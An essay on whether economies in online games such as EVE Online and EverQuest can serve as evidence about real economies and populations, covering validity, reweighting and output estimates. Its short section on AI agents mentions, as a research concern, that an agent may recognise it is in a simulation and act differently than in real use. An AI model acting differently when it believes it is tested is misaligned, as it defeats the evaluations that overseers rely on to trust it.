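# Game Worlds as Evidence About Behavior in Real Economies

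## Game economies and what researchers hope to learn from them

A massively multiplayer online game, or MMO, is a shared world in which thousands of players act at once. Each player controls a character, called an avatar, and the world carries on when that player logs off. Most MMOs have a game economy, in which players produce and consume goods and trade them for a currency that exists only inside the game. EverQuest (1999), EVE Online (2003) and World of Warcraft (2004) recur in the research. World of Warcraft had 7.6 million subscribers in mid-2014, as Kim notes in *The Predecessors of Bitcoin* (2015).

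In 2001 the economist Edward Castronova described Norrath, the world of EverQuest, with the statistics economists keep for countries. Since then economists, epidemiologists and AI researchers have used game worlds to study how people, and now AI systems, trade, cooperate and take risks. They usually hope to draw a conclusion about a real economy and population outside the game, called the target. Whether a game can help depends a good deal on how its economy works.

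### One ship, from ore to wreck

In EVE Online, a space game from the Icelandic company CCP Games, a player can mine an asteroid for an ore called veldspar. The program creates the ore as the player mines it. Designers call a rule that adds goods or currency to the game world a faucet, and a rule that destroys them a sink. *Macroeconomic Conceptualization in EVE Online* (Rempel, 2020), a Boston College honors thesis, describes the whole economy as pipes that run from faucets to sinks, with the players in between.

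The miner refines the veldspar into the mineral tritanium and puts it up for sale. *The impact of functional and social value on the price of goods* (Hoefman, Bramson and colleagues, 2018) describes the market as a double auction, in which buyers post what they would pay, sellers post what they would accept, and the system matches them. Two thirds of all transactions take place in a single trading hub. Elsewhere, prices differ from place to place because players see only the quotes for their own region, as the economic sociologist Vili Lehdonvirta points out in the University of Sydney's *Economics for Orcs* (2014). Some players make their living by buying tritanium where it is cheap and hauling it to where it is expensive.

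A shipbuilder buys the tritanium along with other minerals and turns them into a hull. Hulls are among the few things in the game that only players make, according to EVE University, a wiki for players. When a pilot buys the ship and loses it in battle, the game permanently deletes it. This deletion is the sink, and it can be large. *War spikes in the Eve Online universe* (Varoufakis, 2014) put the damage from a huge battle in January 2014 at hundreds of thousands of dollars and many months of skilled labor. Destruction on this scale also keeps shipbuilders in business, because players would soon have all the ships they wanted if none were ever destroyed.

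Currency also has faucets and sinks. When the pilot pays the builder in ISK, EVE's currency, the total amount of ISK stays the same. New ISK appears when the program pays a player for completing a mission or shooting down computer-controlled pirates. In MMOs generally, currency disappears when players pay the program, for example in transaction taxes, maintenance costs or purchases from its shops. Many of those shops belong to non-player characters, which the program controls, such as a shopkeeper with fixed prices. Rempel gives the example of a miner who sells ore to such a character. The ore disappears and the miner receives newly created currency, so the sale is both a sink for goods and a faucet for currency.

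### Who sets prices and who controls the money

In EVE, players set most prices by auction. CCP decides which items exist (12,709 by Hoefman and colleagues' count) and what each one does. The program still limits prices. If a non-player character will always buy a good at a given price, no player needs to sell it for less. Engadget's *EVE Evolved* (2010) explained that insurance has a similar effect on basic ships, because few owners will sell a hull for less than the insurance would pay if it were destroyed. The program is also the only source of some goods, including the books from which avatars learn skills.

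A game's operator, the company that runs it, can change its rules and supply of resources, and in EVE such changes have moved prices. Scientific American's *What Can Virtual-World Economists Tell Us about Real-World Economies?* recounts how CCP, EVE's operator, stocked a new asteroid belt with far too much zydrine, a mineral that is usually rare. The price fell for six months, to half its normal level, until the developers changed the rules so that refining yielded less zydrine. In the winter of 2009, CCP cracked down on players who used automated mining programs and, fearing a shortage, added too much veldspar. According to EVE University, the price of tritanium fell from about 4.1 ISK a unit to 2.4.

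Both episodes appear to fit the textbook model of supply and demand, and Eyjólfur Guðmundsson, the economist whom CCP had hired by then, took the zydrine case as proof of a working economy. That seems fair, but in each case a company changed the supply by editing its product, and a government cannot add ore to the ground. *On Virtual Economies* (Castronova, 2003) explains how this difference affects policy. Economists warn governments against fixing prices because a price set too high leaves a surplus that somebody must buy, and a price set too low leaves a shortage. A game's operator can delete the surplus or create the missing goods at almost no cost, so price controls that fail in a real economy may work well in a game.

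The operator also acts as the central bank. Madden's *Synthetic Worlds* (2006), a review of Castronova's book of the same name for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes how Sony's programmers controlled Norrath's money supply through what non-player characters paid out and took in. They had no interest rate to set. Controlling the inflow of money does not amount to controlling prices. EVE Online's *Monthly Economic Report* (2026) for March recorded a 17% rise in the currency coming from faucets while every price index continued to fall. One month proves little, but other factors were clearly affecting prices as well.

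Operators also want something different from their economies than governments do. In an essay for the University of Sydney, Lehdonvirta imagines a textbook economist who tries to make EVE efficient by showing everyone every price in the galaxy and then abolishing distance. The market would improve, but nobody would pay to play in it. Operators deliberately keep some of this friction because trade gives players a reason to deal with one another, and players with ties to others stay and pay for longer.

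### Real-money trading

Game currency has a price in ordinary money because players buy and sell it, along with game goods and whole avatars, for dollars or won, a practice called real-money trading. According to Kim, the buyer and seller usually find each other on a website outside the game, the buyer pays by bank transfer or a service such as PayPal, and the seller's avatar hands the currency to the buyer's avatar inside the game. Repeating this for every item would be inconvenient, so players exchange a sum of money once and then shop within the game.

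Game currencies have exchange rates with real money. In 2001 a dollar bought 120 of Norrath's platinum pieces on eBay, according to Madden, and in 2015 a billion ISK was worth about $15, according to Hoefman and colleagues. At that rate, the 21 versions of one weapon upgrade in their data ranged in price from a tenth of a cent to about $150. Rates also differ within a single game, because operators split players among separate servers, each running its own copy of the world, and usually don't let players move currency between them. World of Warcraft had about 1,000 servers in 2013.

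Some players repeat dull tasks all day to collect game currency and sell it for real money, a business that Kim, citing an earlier report, puts at $1.8 billion in 2007. The new currency causes inflation, and operators respond by banning the sellers and adding sinks, which take currency out of the game. Their policies on the trade have ranged from prohibition to indifference, and Diablo III ran its own real-money auction house. Castronova's 2003 paper explains that each sale benefits both parties, but a player who started poor and advanced through effort enjoys that progress less next to someone who bought the same armor for hundreds of dollars.

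Real-money trading matters to researchers because it gives players stakes, meaning something to gain or lose by a choice, whether in money, time, standing or safety. Hoefman and colleagues argue that EVE players behave realistically in economic terms because ISK has outside value and losses are permanent, which makes players careful. The premise is reasonable, but their study of prices assumes it rather than testing it. A tenth of a cent is unlikely to make anyone careful, and for many players the hours spent earning a ship must matter more than its price in dollars.

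### What most games leave out

The article in Scientific American noted that virtual economies have no real subsistence living. A player who loses everything in a game has lost a great deal of time but can still eat. Lehdonvirta goes further and argues that games have no economic problem in the usual sense. Designers invent the needs by making otherwise useless objects desirable. They also enforce the scarcity in code and could end it with a few keystrokes.

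Players don't have to work either, apart from those who sell currency for a living. Economists usually treat work as a burden that people accept for pay. Castronova observed that the reverse holds in a game, since players with nothing to do are bored and unhappy. Even growth can do harm, because the challenges become too easy for richer avatars. Although play is voluntary, about a third of adult EverQuest players in Castronova's 2001 survey spent more hours a week in Norrath than in paid employment.

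EVE also offers little evidence about debt. Rempel reports that the game has no lending banks, run by either the operator or players, because nobody can force a borrower to repay. One player did open an "EVE Intergalactic Bank" but stole deposits worth around $170,000. Small loans do occur inside player-run corporations, where social pressure can take the place of a court. Without banks, there is no credit cycle or interest rate to study, so researchers can't investigate much of what central bankers would most like to know.

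A player can also quit on any evening, or drop a disgraced avatar and return as someone else, whereas a person with a mortgage and a reputation in a small town can do neither. Players do lose something by leaving. Castronova noted that an experienced player who moves to another game starts there weak and poor. But that loss is much smaller than the loss from leaving a country or a trade. Anyone who uses games to study fraud, panic or revolt has to account for how easily participants can leave.

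### What attracts researchers all the same

Economists who study real markets work from samples, surveys and tax returns. An MMO's computers record every transaction by every participant and hold an exact description of every good. Hoefman and colleagues could therefore pick out 39 pairs of ship parts that performed identically but differed in a label of exclusivity. Players paid on average seven times as much for the more exclusive one. In a market for wine or houses, the more expensive item could always be better in some way that the data missed. Complete records can still contain errors. EVE Online's *Monthly Economic Report* (2025) for October noted that its figures for faucets and sinks did not match its figures for the money supply, because the two came from different sources.

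A second attraction of game worlds is that separate servers can show how the same history might have gone differently. Nobody can rerun the 1930s with a different central bank, but Castronova (2005), in *On the Research Value of Large Games*, pointed out that EverQuest's 40 servers had each started from the same world, which made them 40 replays of one history. The servers were nearly identical, but they differed in age and some had different rules. Players had also sorted themselves among the servers, which is an example of selection, the process by which some people, and not others, end up in the group under study.

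Copies of a game world are even more useful when researchers can change the rules on some of them. In *Virtual Worlds as Petri Dishes for the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Castronova and Falk (2008) proposed running many servers side by side, altering one variable on a few, and comparing the results. Castronova also suggested that central banks test changes in the money supply on one of two identical worlds, though Madden thought the Federal Reserve was unlikely to consult experts on Norrath any time soon. Operators already experiment for their own purposes; the head of the game company Valve said in 2011 that the company had changed prices without notice to see how purchases responded.

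The economist Tyler Cowen was unpersuaded. He told Scientific American that virtual worlds at the time were one-time simulations, and that without a controlled experiment "you don't know what to make of it". Better design can address that objection more easily than his other one, that people play for fun and work for money to live on.

In *Virtual Worlds Don't Exist*, Lehdonvirta argues that MMOs are not sealed off from the rest of players' lives, as the comparison to a laboratory assumes. Players talk about school and work while they play, guilds recruit by time zone, and alliances in EVE start battles when their rivals are likely to be asleep. If players bring their ordinary habits and values into the game, their behavior there is better evidence about ordinary life. But researchers who observe only what happens on the server will miss some of its causes.

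### Internal and external validity

Cowen's two doubts concern a study's internal and external validity. Internal validity is the degree to which the study shows that its supposed cause produced the effect in the setting studied. External validity is the degree to which the result holds in other settings and populations.

Suppose a gardener gives a new fertilizer to one row of tomatoes in a greenhouse but not to the next, and the fertilized row grows taller. If that row also stood nearer the window, the extra light may have caused the difference, so the trial has poor internal validity. If the gardener had tossed a coin to decide whether each plant got fertilizer, the fertilizer would be the likely cause. A neighbor with an outdoor plot on heavy clay still wouldn't know whether to buy it. That is a question of external validity, and randomizing more plants in the greenhouse wouldn't answer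 it.

Identical servers and adjustable rules address the first kind of doubt. On the second, Castronova made a bold claim in his 2005 paper: it is "indisputable" that supply and demand work in EverQuest exactly as they do in San Diego, since they work in Nairobi and Beijing and worked in ancient Athens. That may well be true of the general tendency, but it tells us little about amounts, such as how far sales fall when a price rises by a tenth, and policy usually depends on amounts. Castronova and Falk were more careful three years later, arguing that nobody can judge the validity of a research setting without knowing the research question. Psychologists have learned a great deal about mammalian cognition from rat mazes, which are nothing like ordinary life.

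Players are also unrepresentative of the general population. In 2006, the average EVE user was 27 and male. Guðmundsson replied that the business world often has a similar makeup. That similarity helps researchers who want to study a trading floor, but not those who want to study a whole country.

### People and AI agents

Researchers first used games to learn about people from how players behave. They now also use games to study AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions over many steps toward a goal. Google DeepMind, for example, is using EVE Online to study agents' memory and long-range planning, as Scarr reports in *EVE Online Puts the Hardest Part of “Living Games” to the Test* (2026).

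Hunger and rent shape what people do outside a game, so their absence inside it seriously weakens conclusions about people. This matters less for AI agents, which face neither pressure in either setting. The same model can also be used in both a game and a real shop, whereas studies of players have to generalize from gamers to everyone else. But the agent in the shop may have different instructions and tools, and it will deal with customers who never agreed to play. An agent may also recognize that it is in a simulation and act differently than it would in real use.

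In 2008 Castronova and Falk saw an advantage in virtual worlds because they contained real humans, whereas economists' computer simulations used simple programs that always made the "rational" choice. Those programs were stand-ins for people, but an AI agent that may one day buy and sell in real markets is worth studying in its own right, whether or not it resembles a person.

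## Theory: when a result carries over from one setting to another

To predict whether a tomato variety that grows well in a greenhouse will also grow well in a clay plot, a gardener needs to know which differences between the two affect tomatoes. Economists have argued over the same problem with laboratory experiments, in which volunteers, mostly students, divide small sums of money while a researcher keeps the records. Most of that argument also applies to online games.

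### Money, conscience and scrutiny

Laboratory experiments often make people look generous. In the dictator game, one person receives a sum such as $10 and decides how much to hand to a stranger, who has no say. Usually more than 60% of people give something, and the average gift is about a fifth of the money. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, asked how far such generosity extends outside the laboratory. Their model splits the value of a choice into two parts:

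`U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)`

U is utility, the total value of the choice to the person making it, and a is the action they take. W is the effect on their wealth, which depends on the action and on v, the stakes. M is the moral satisfaction or discomfort they get from the action, which varies with the stakes because people feel worse about an act that costs others more. M also depends on n, the strength of the social norm against the action, and on s, the scrutiny the person is under.

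Some choices have no moral side, such as picking a stock fund over a bond fund. The moral term, M, then drops out, and the person takes the more profitable option. In other cases, people give up some money for the sake of conscience, and they give up more when the norm is stronger or somebody is watching. Higher stakes usually make people favor money more, but not always, because the stakes, v, appear in both the moral term and the money term.

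List's experiments with sports-card dealers are good evidence on how scrutiny affects behavior. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, although nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to the same group of dealers at a card show, without telling the dealers they were in an experiment. There, price and quality were only weakly related, except where the buyer could check the quality and might come back. In dictator games, Hoffman and colleagues found that 46% of people gave at least $3 out of $10 under ordinary conditions, but only 16% did so when the experimenter could not tell who had given what. Two later studies cast doubt on that result.

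The evidence on stakes is more mixed. In one experiment, the median gift fell from 40% to 20% of the money when the sum rose from $10 to $100, but another team found no difference between $10 and $40.

Levitt and List also worry that results depend on the options and time an experiment allows. People who can give away part of their $10 often do, but they give little if the rules also let them take up to $10 from the other person. In a field experiment on pay, workers who received an unexpected raise worked harder than others for only a few hours. An hour-long laboratory session would have shown the extra effort but not its end. MMOs have an advantage in the time they allow, since people play them for months or years.

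Applied to an MMO, the model implies errors in both directions. Low stakes should make players more generous than people outside the game. Anonymity should make them less generous, as should a weaker norm against robbing strangers where the rules of play permit it. The model also has no term for fun, though a player may attack a trader for pleasure and gain neither money nor a clear conscience. For AI agents, the closest equivalent to scrutiny is evaluation awareness, an AI's recognition that it is in a test or simulation rather than in real use.

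### List's four conditions

List (2020), in *Non est Disputandum de Generalizability?*, turned concerns of this kind into a checklist. The paper is a satire in which a prosecutor tries to have empirical economics abolished, but the judge's ruling is meant seriously. In it, List asks authors to report on selection, attrition, naturalness and scaling.

To check for selection effects, researchers should compare the participants with the population they came from, and then with the target population. For a survey of EVE players, this means comparing respondents with all players, and then players with, say, the consumers of a country. Even if the respondents resemble players as a whole, players may still differ from those consumers.

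Attrition concerns who dropped out or failed to comply, and why. It matters a great deal in games because players can easily leave. If an operator doubles a tax and the angriest tenth of the players quit, the records of those who remain will make the original population seem more tolerant of taxes than it was.

Naturalness is how closely the study resembles the target in the task, the setting and the time allowed. List counts norms, stakes and people's familiarity with the choice as part of it, so naturalness covers most of the Levitt and List model.

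Scaling concerns what happens when a program grows. List's example is a preschool program in Chicago Heights, Illinois. If it worked because it employed the 20 best teachers in town, the city would have to hire weaker teachers or pay more to expand it to the whole south side of Chicago, which might take 2,000 teachers. This problem may not appear at all in a game, because an operator can copy a shopkeeper 2,000 times at almost no cost.

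List also argues that once researchers have reported on the four conditions, a critic has to name a difference that would plausibly change the result. The prosecutor in the satire fails to do this, dismissing Louis Pasteur's anthrax trial because every sheep was white, even though all 25 vaccinated sheep lived and all 25 unvaccinated sheep died. The objection "Gamers aren't normal people" has the same flaw. It would be better to object that most of these players are young men and that young men may take more risks, because somebody can check that.

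### Camerer's reply

Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) report in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* that the economist Colin Camerer argued that scrutiny, stakes and the other factors change behavior less than Levitt and List suggested, and that researchers can alter an experiment to resemble a particular setting when they need to. He saw no evidence that experiments altered this way fail to generalize. He also compared estimates of impatience and of loss aversion, which is how much more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases. Laboratory estimates differed from field estimates about as much as laboratory estimates differed from one another.

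Al-Ubaydli and List, in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, answered that nobody could draw strong conclusions until more field experiments had linked the laboratory to the settings of interest. The two sides agree more than this exchange suggests. List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, rejects the view that the recent enthusiasm for field experiments counts against lab experiments. Levitt and List had said that their warnings apply equally to data from natural settings, since sumo wrestlers and card dealers aren't representative of everyone either.

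Camerer's defense supports evidence from games less well than evidence from laboratories, because it covers experiments that researchers designed to resemble a target setting, and CCP designed EVE as a game people would pay to play. Camerer also argued that external validity matters only for forecasts about policy, and that an experiment on general principles does not need it. Kessler and Vesterlund disagree, and they seem right, because a general principle should hold outside the experiment that tested it.

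### Direction, magnitude and mechanism

Kessler and Vesterlund think much of the dispute was about the wrong question. Most experimenters want to know the direction of an effect, or whether an outcome rises or falls when the cause changes. Their critics were asking about its magnitude, or how much the outcome changes.

The direction of an effect carries over to another setting under fairly weak conditions. The outcome has to keep moving the same way as the cause increases, and no other difference between the settings may reverse the relationship. The size of the effect carries over unchanged only if it does not depend on background conditions and each further unit of the cause does as much as the one before. Few settings meet both of these conditions. In one field experiment, raising a charity's seed money from 10% to 67% of its goal increased contributions nearly sixfold, but few people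 would expect the same increase at another charity. Even in a similar setting, repeating a study tends to produce a smaller effect. Economist Writing Every Day's *Most Published Research Findings Are Directionally Correct* suggested halving published effects as a rule of thumb, after an attempt to replicate hundreds of social science papers.

An effect sometimes reverses direction from one setting to another. In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays, including the losers. Theory and laboratory experiments both indicated that charities would raise more money this way than by other methods, but in field experiments they raised less. The laboratory studies had assumed that everyone would take part, but in the field many potential donors stayed out.

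A second reversal involved Dutch auctions, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it. They raised less money than sealed-bid auctions in the laboratory but more in the field. The price fell by around 1% or 2% of its maximum every second in the laboratory, and by about 5% a day in the field. When Katok and Kwasnica made the price fall more slowly in a laboratory, Dutch auctions raised more than sealed-bid auctions there too.

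Kessler and Vesterlund stress that each reversal came from an ordinary rule that a researcher could have changed. They knew of no case in which the usual features of laboratories, such as being watched, had reversed the direction of an effect. This is reassuring about laboratory experiments, but a commercial game is made of rules like the speed of that clock, which the operator chose for reasons other than research.

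A mechanism is the process by which a cause produces an effect. Researchers who know the mechanism can predict where else the effect should appear. For instance, people give more to a charity when they hear that others have given a lot. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund found this in the laboratory only when donors were unsure how good the cause was, so donors probably treated a large gift as a sign of quality. If so, new donors should respond more than regular ones, and field evidence supports this prediction.

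Similar outcomes do not establish a shared mechanism, however. *Predicting Real World Behaviors from Virtual World Data* (Ahmad, Shen and colleagues, 2014) discusses a study by Johnson and colleagues, who found that a single model could reproduce the sizes of both World of Warcraft guilds (lasting teams of players) and Los Angeles street gangs. In that model, groups form to assemble a useful range of skills, and Johnson and colleagues concluded that the same process was at work in both settings. When Ahmad and colleagues applied the model to guilds in EverQuest II, they got almost the opposite result. They could reproduce the pattern with a model in which people join others like themselves, a model that Johnson and colleagues had explicitly ruled out.

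### Calculating a magnitude for the target

Sometimes a researcher can correct a magnitude for the differences between two populations. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that the literature is full of "threats" to generalization and says little about the assumptions that would permit it. They set out to state those assumptions. In the simplest case, the study population and the target differ only in their mix of people, and the following transport formula applies:

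`P*(y|do(x)) = Σz P(y|do(x),z) P*(z)`

Suppose that a shop doubles the price of an item that every customer has been buying once a week. The symbols then have these meanings:

- `x` is the treatment, here the doubled price. `do(x)` means that somebody set the price at that level, as in an experiment. Observing a high price is different, because the price may be high precisely because demand is strong.
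- `y` is the outcome, here that a customer stops buying.
- `z` is the customer's type, and `Σz` means "add up over all types".
- `P` is a probability among the people studied, here the players of a game, and `P*` is a probability in the target. The vertical bar means "given".
- `P(y|do(x),z)` is therefore the probability that a player of type z stops buying when the price doubles. The experiment supplies this number.
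- `P*(z)` is the share of the target that belongs to type z. A census or a survey can supply it.
- `P*(y|do(x))` is the answer, the share of customers in the target who would stop buying.

Suppose doubling the price cuts purchases by 60% among type A people and by 20% among type B people. In a game where 80% of players are type A, purchases fall by 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%. In a target setting where only 30% of people are type A, they would fall by 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32%. A researcher who applied the 52% figure to the target setting would overstate the fall by more than half, even though the experiment was sound.

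The example assumes that everyone buys the same amount at the old price. If each type A customer in the target had bought three times as many items as each type B customer at that price, total purchases would fall by 42.5%. The right weights for total sales are each type's share of the original purchases. Weighting by the number of customers instead would be a serious mistake in any market where a few people do most of the spending.

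Real populations contain types of people who respond differently. People often demand more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it, a pattern called the endowment effect. List found it among inexperienced traders of collectibles but could not detect it among experienced ones. An MMO full of veteran traders might therefore show no endowment effect, while a country of occasional sellers would.

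Statisticians have reweighted results in this way for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim add an account of when it is legitimate. The formula holds only if people of a given type respond the same way in both settings, and data from the game cannot establish this. A company that randomizes prices among its players, as King Digital has done, can learn how each type of player responds in the game, but not whether the same type responds that way at a supermarket.

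### What reweighting cannot repair

Suppose the target also contains a type C, perhaps retired people who never play online games. The target is 30% type A, 50% type B and 20% type C. Types A and B account for a fall of 0.3 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 28%. Nobody knows how type C would respond. If none of them stop buying, the total fall is 28%, and if all of them do, it is 48%. Adding ten million more players to the study would not narrow that range, because none of them would be type C. A type that is rare in the game, but not absent, causes a milder version of this problem, because a handful of players may have to represent most of the target.

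A rule of the game can be a bigger problem, because it may change how every type responds. For example, a non-player character might sell a slightly worse version of the item at a fixed price. Players would then quickly stop buying the more expensive version because they have a substitute. In a target without that shopkeeper, perhaps only 25% of type A and 10% of type B would stop buying, for a total fall of 14.5%. Any weighted average of 60% and 20% lies between those two numbers, so no weights could produce 14.5%. The researcher would have to learn about the response from the target, or persuade the operator to remove the shopkeeper on some servers and see what happens.

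Researchers can also choose the wrong z. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine applying the results of an experiment in Los Angeles to New York. Age affects how people respond to the treatment, but the researchers have recorded only language skill, which rises with age. If New Yorkers acquire the skill earlier, a New Yorker at a given level is younger than an Angeleno at the same level and will respond differently. Reweighting by skill then gives the wrong answer. Researchers studying games might similarly use hours online as a substitute, because servers log them automatically. But a person who spends forty hours a week online might be an unemployed player in the game and an office worker in the target setting.

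Another mistake is to sort people by something the treatment changes. If a higher price drives players into guilds, where they can share the item, the division between guild members and loners is partly a result of the price. The simple formula weights each type by its current share of the target, but the researcher needs the shares that would exist after the price rise, which are harder to obtain.

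Correct weights do not help if the item in the game is the wrong kind of thing to represent the real good. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, point out that researchers cannot correctly label the cause or the outcome without construct validity, the assurance that a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. Doubling the price of a decorative helmet may be a poor substitute for doubling the price of bread, however well researchers measure the response.

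### The mapping principle

The communication scholar Dmitri Williams, who approached the same problem through games, uses "mapping" for the extent to which people behave in virtual spaces as they do in real ones. As Ahmad and colleagues emphasize, Williams held that researchers have to establish mapping case by case, although the mapping principle is sometimes taken to mean that behavior maps in general. Researchers also have to establish mapping between one game and another, as the dispute over guilds shows.

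The blog Bowling Bash summarizes several groups of variables that Williams proposed checking when judging whether a result carries over. One is group size, which ranges from individuals and pairs to communities and societies. A result about pairs may not hold for a crowd. Another group covers participants' characteristics, such as personality, motives and demographics.

Other variables describe the design of the world. These include persistence, meaning whether the world and its consequences last after a player logs off, whether the game rewards competition or cooperation, and the cost of a behavior. Williams considered cost the key to external validity, which requires players to perceive the risks and costs in the game as being as powerful as those outside it. Cost corresponds roughly to the stakes in Levitt and List's model, except that Williams asks how large the stakes feel. That seems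 the better question for a game, where players risk time as well as money.

The last variable is the direction of influence. Habits from outside may shape behavior in the game, experiences in the game may shape behavior outside, or both cause and effect may occur within the game. A study of one direction is weak evidence about another. For example, finding that cautious people play cautiously doesn't show that playing cautiously makes people manage their pensions more carefully.

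Williams applied the scheme to experiments by Nick Yee and colleagues, who found that some everyday habits persist between avatars, including how far apart people stand and the greater respect they show to tall people. The experiments involved pairs with human-looking avatars, and the researchers examined only one participant trait, gender. Larger groups, or people playing as penguins or spaceships, might behave differently.

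The scheme helps researchers find gaps of this kind, but it is a checklist and doesn't specify how much weight each variable should get. They could use it to see that demographics matter, but not to adjust the 52% figure to 32%.

Some mappings fail because of researchers' mistakes. Ahmad and colleagues use "mismapping" for comparisons that rest on a shared word or a misunderstanding of the game. They doubt that guilds resemble ethnic street gangs more than superficially, because guilds range from playgroups to organizations run on military lines. They recommend that any paper making such comparisons have at least one author who has played the game, with a suggested minimum of about 20 hours.

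### Whether a game is a separate place

Talk of mapping implies two separate places. Lehdonvirta denies that MMOs are sealed off from players' lives, and blames the phrase "virtual world" for the idea that they are. A game has no population in the sense that a country does, because nobody has settled how much play makes someone an inhabitant and many people run several avatars. Life outside the game also affects its economy. In one MMO, the prices of certain goods rose and fell with the time of day, because Japanese and North American players wanted different things and logged on at different hours. Some Chinese guilds have as many as a hundred thousand members and move from game to game, keeping their feuds and alliances.

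Lehdonvirta mainly objects to treating each server as an independent society. Castronova had observed players gathering at particular meeting places without any apparent agreement, and took this as evidence that a theory of coordination works for whole societies. Lehdonvirta replies that the players may have voted on a meeting place in an online forum, or that people with avatars on several servers may have brought the custom with them. If the custom spread between servers this way, what look like many separate confirmations of the theory could be only one. Williams also worried that servers might not be truly independent.

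As an alternative, Lehdonvirta borrows the sociologist Anselm Strauss's idea of social worlds, which are overlapping spheres of shared activity and conversation. EVE and London's world of finance are two examples, and the same person may belong to both. Researchers who take this view have to explain why they chose an MMO, whether its server records capture enough of the activity, and which group of people their results describe. They also have to reword their surveys, because a question about how much World of Warcraft interferes with "real life" makes little sense to someone who plays it with family.

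The objection is strong against Castronova's idea of replaying history on parallel servers. It is weaker against an experiment in which the operator randomly assigns individual players to different prices, although players who compare prices on a forum could spoil that experiment too. Lehdonvirta does not object to studying how players make economic decisions, as long as researchers treat the players as a large group of people using a particular site.

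Drawing on behavioral data from online games, Ducheneaut (2010) argues in *Massively multiplayer online games as living laboratories* that assuming a direct mapping between game and real-world behavior is too optimistic in some cases, but perhaps less so than one might think. Where the mapping fails, researchers should be able to explain why and then remove the factors responsible.

How well this works depends on why the result fails to carry over. If the game has too many type A players, a survey of the target setting and some arithmetic are enough to correct the result. If one of the game's rules is responsible, someone has to change that rule. If a type of player is missing from the game, researchers can't work out its response from any explanation. Explanations are also easy to produce after the fact. Ahmad and colleagues list five possible explanations for the conflicting results on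 guilds, from a fluke in the original match to a common process that nobody has yet discovered, and they leave open which is correct.

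## Measuring whole game economies

Governments summarize an economy with a few statistics, such as output per person, inflation and the distribution of wealth. Researchers have computed the same statistics for games and compared them with those of real countries. A close match would suggest that similar forces operate in both, but the dispute over guilds is a reason for caution, because two different processes could produce the same pattern in that case.

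### Wages and output

Castronova (2001) wrote *Virtual Worlds*, an economic report on Norrath, the world of EverQuest, after playing the game for several months. A notice on two fan message boards brought 3,619 replies to an online survey in about 48 hours. Castronova combined these with prices from websites where players auctioned avatars and platinum pieces for dollars. In 616 currency auctions, a platinum piece cost slightly more than a cent on average. Jones (2015) observed that statistics the public already knew from real economies made a virtual one easier to understand.

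Castronova estimated an hourly wage in the game by comparing the wealth of 7,397 avatars with the hours their owners had spent on them. Each extra hour was associated with another 319 platinum pieces in cash and equipment, worth $3.42 at the auction rate. Players earned an average of $20.74 an hour at their paid jobs. The average was $17.57 for the roughly one-fifth of respondents who agreed that they lived in Norrath and merely traveled outside it. Castronova took the $14.15 difference between their pay at work and the game wage as the value of the pleasure they got from an hour in the game. This assumes they could have spent that hour working for pay, which many students and salaried employees could not.

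One player could probably have earned $3.42 an hour by selling platinum, but players could not all have done so at once. On an ordinary weekday, buyers on one auction site spent about $13,000 on Norrathian goods, avatars and currency. Over a year, that would come to about 3.5% of Castronova's estimate of Norrath's output. If every player had tried to sell, the price of platinum would surely have collapsed. It had already fallen by more than a quarter between May and September 2001.

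The respondents were also unusually keen players, since they read fan sites. Castronova counted avatars on the servers and reweighted the survey to match the true mix of experience levels. This reweighting made little difference to the results, and it can't correct for whatever else leads a person to answer a survey about EverQuest.

To estimate total output, Castronova used 651 auctions of avatars, which implied a price of about $13 per experience level. Players were adding about $15,000 worth of levels an hour, or $135 million a year. Castronova reported this as $2,266 per person, which would have made Norrath the 77th richest country, roughly equal to Russia. Slate reported that nearly 16,000 people had downloaded the paper within a year, a record for the online economics archive that hosted it.

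The ranking depends heavily on who counts as the population. Output of $2,266 per person implies a population of about 60,000, the average number of players logged on at any moment, but EverQuest had about 400,000 subscribers. Dividing by subscribers gives about $340 per person. The smaller population has some justification, because players spent about 60,000 person-years in Norrath each year. But Russia's output per person is calculated using all residents, whether awake or asleep, so dividing Norrath's output by all subscribers gives a closer comparison.

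Eight years later, Castronova, Williams and colleagues had far better data for *As Real as Real?* (2009). Sony gave them records of 314 million transactions in the game's sequel, EverQuest II. According to USC Annenberg, where Williams taught, output on one server was between $130 and $164 a year per registered user, about the same as in Liberia or Burundi.

Norrath's apparent fall from Russia's level to Burundi's in eight years came from a change in accounting. Castronova had counted levels gained, while the later team counted goods sold and divided by everyone who had registered. Williams also pointed out that players seem to consume much of what they produce, which a measure based on sales misses. A game's rank among countries therefore depends more on the accounting method than on the game.

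EverQuest II players differed from the public. International Business Times' *Virtual economies in videogames used as case studies* reported that 80% were male and that their average household income was $84,000, compared with $57,000 for the general population. Complete transaction records avoid the bias that comes from who answers a survey, but they still cover only people who chose to play.

### A new server with the same totals

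During the EverQuest II study, Sony opened a new server with the same rules as the existing ones. The new server's economy started from nothing, but its totals soon nearly matched those of the older servers. Castronova, Williams and colleagues concluded that "code is law", a phrase associated with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. They meant that the design of a virtual world may largely explain its economic results.

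Two groups of strangers ended up with the same totals, so the totals did not come from chance differences in the groups' histories or personalities. People may simply respond to the same incentives in the same way. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use servers as copies of one another.

Two servers may also produce similar totals because the program leaves players little choice. Suppose it creates 100 coins and 5 pelts for every hour of wolf hunting, and 1,000 players on each server hunt for two hours a day. Both servers will record 200,000 new coins and 10,000 pelts a day, whatever the players think about money, saving or risk. A researcher could learn the hunting rules from this match, but nothing about how people trade. The researcher would learn more from the price of pelts, unless a non-player character offered to buy them at a fixed price.

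Lehdonvirta's doubt about treating servers as independent applies here too, since experienced players could have brought their ideas about prices to the new server. Slate had similarly suggested that the original game's markets resembled real ones partly because players knew how real markets worked. It compared the players to Central Europeans, who had a history of capitalism to draw on when communism fell.

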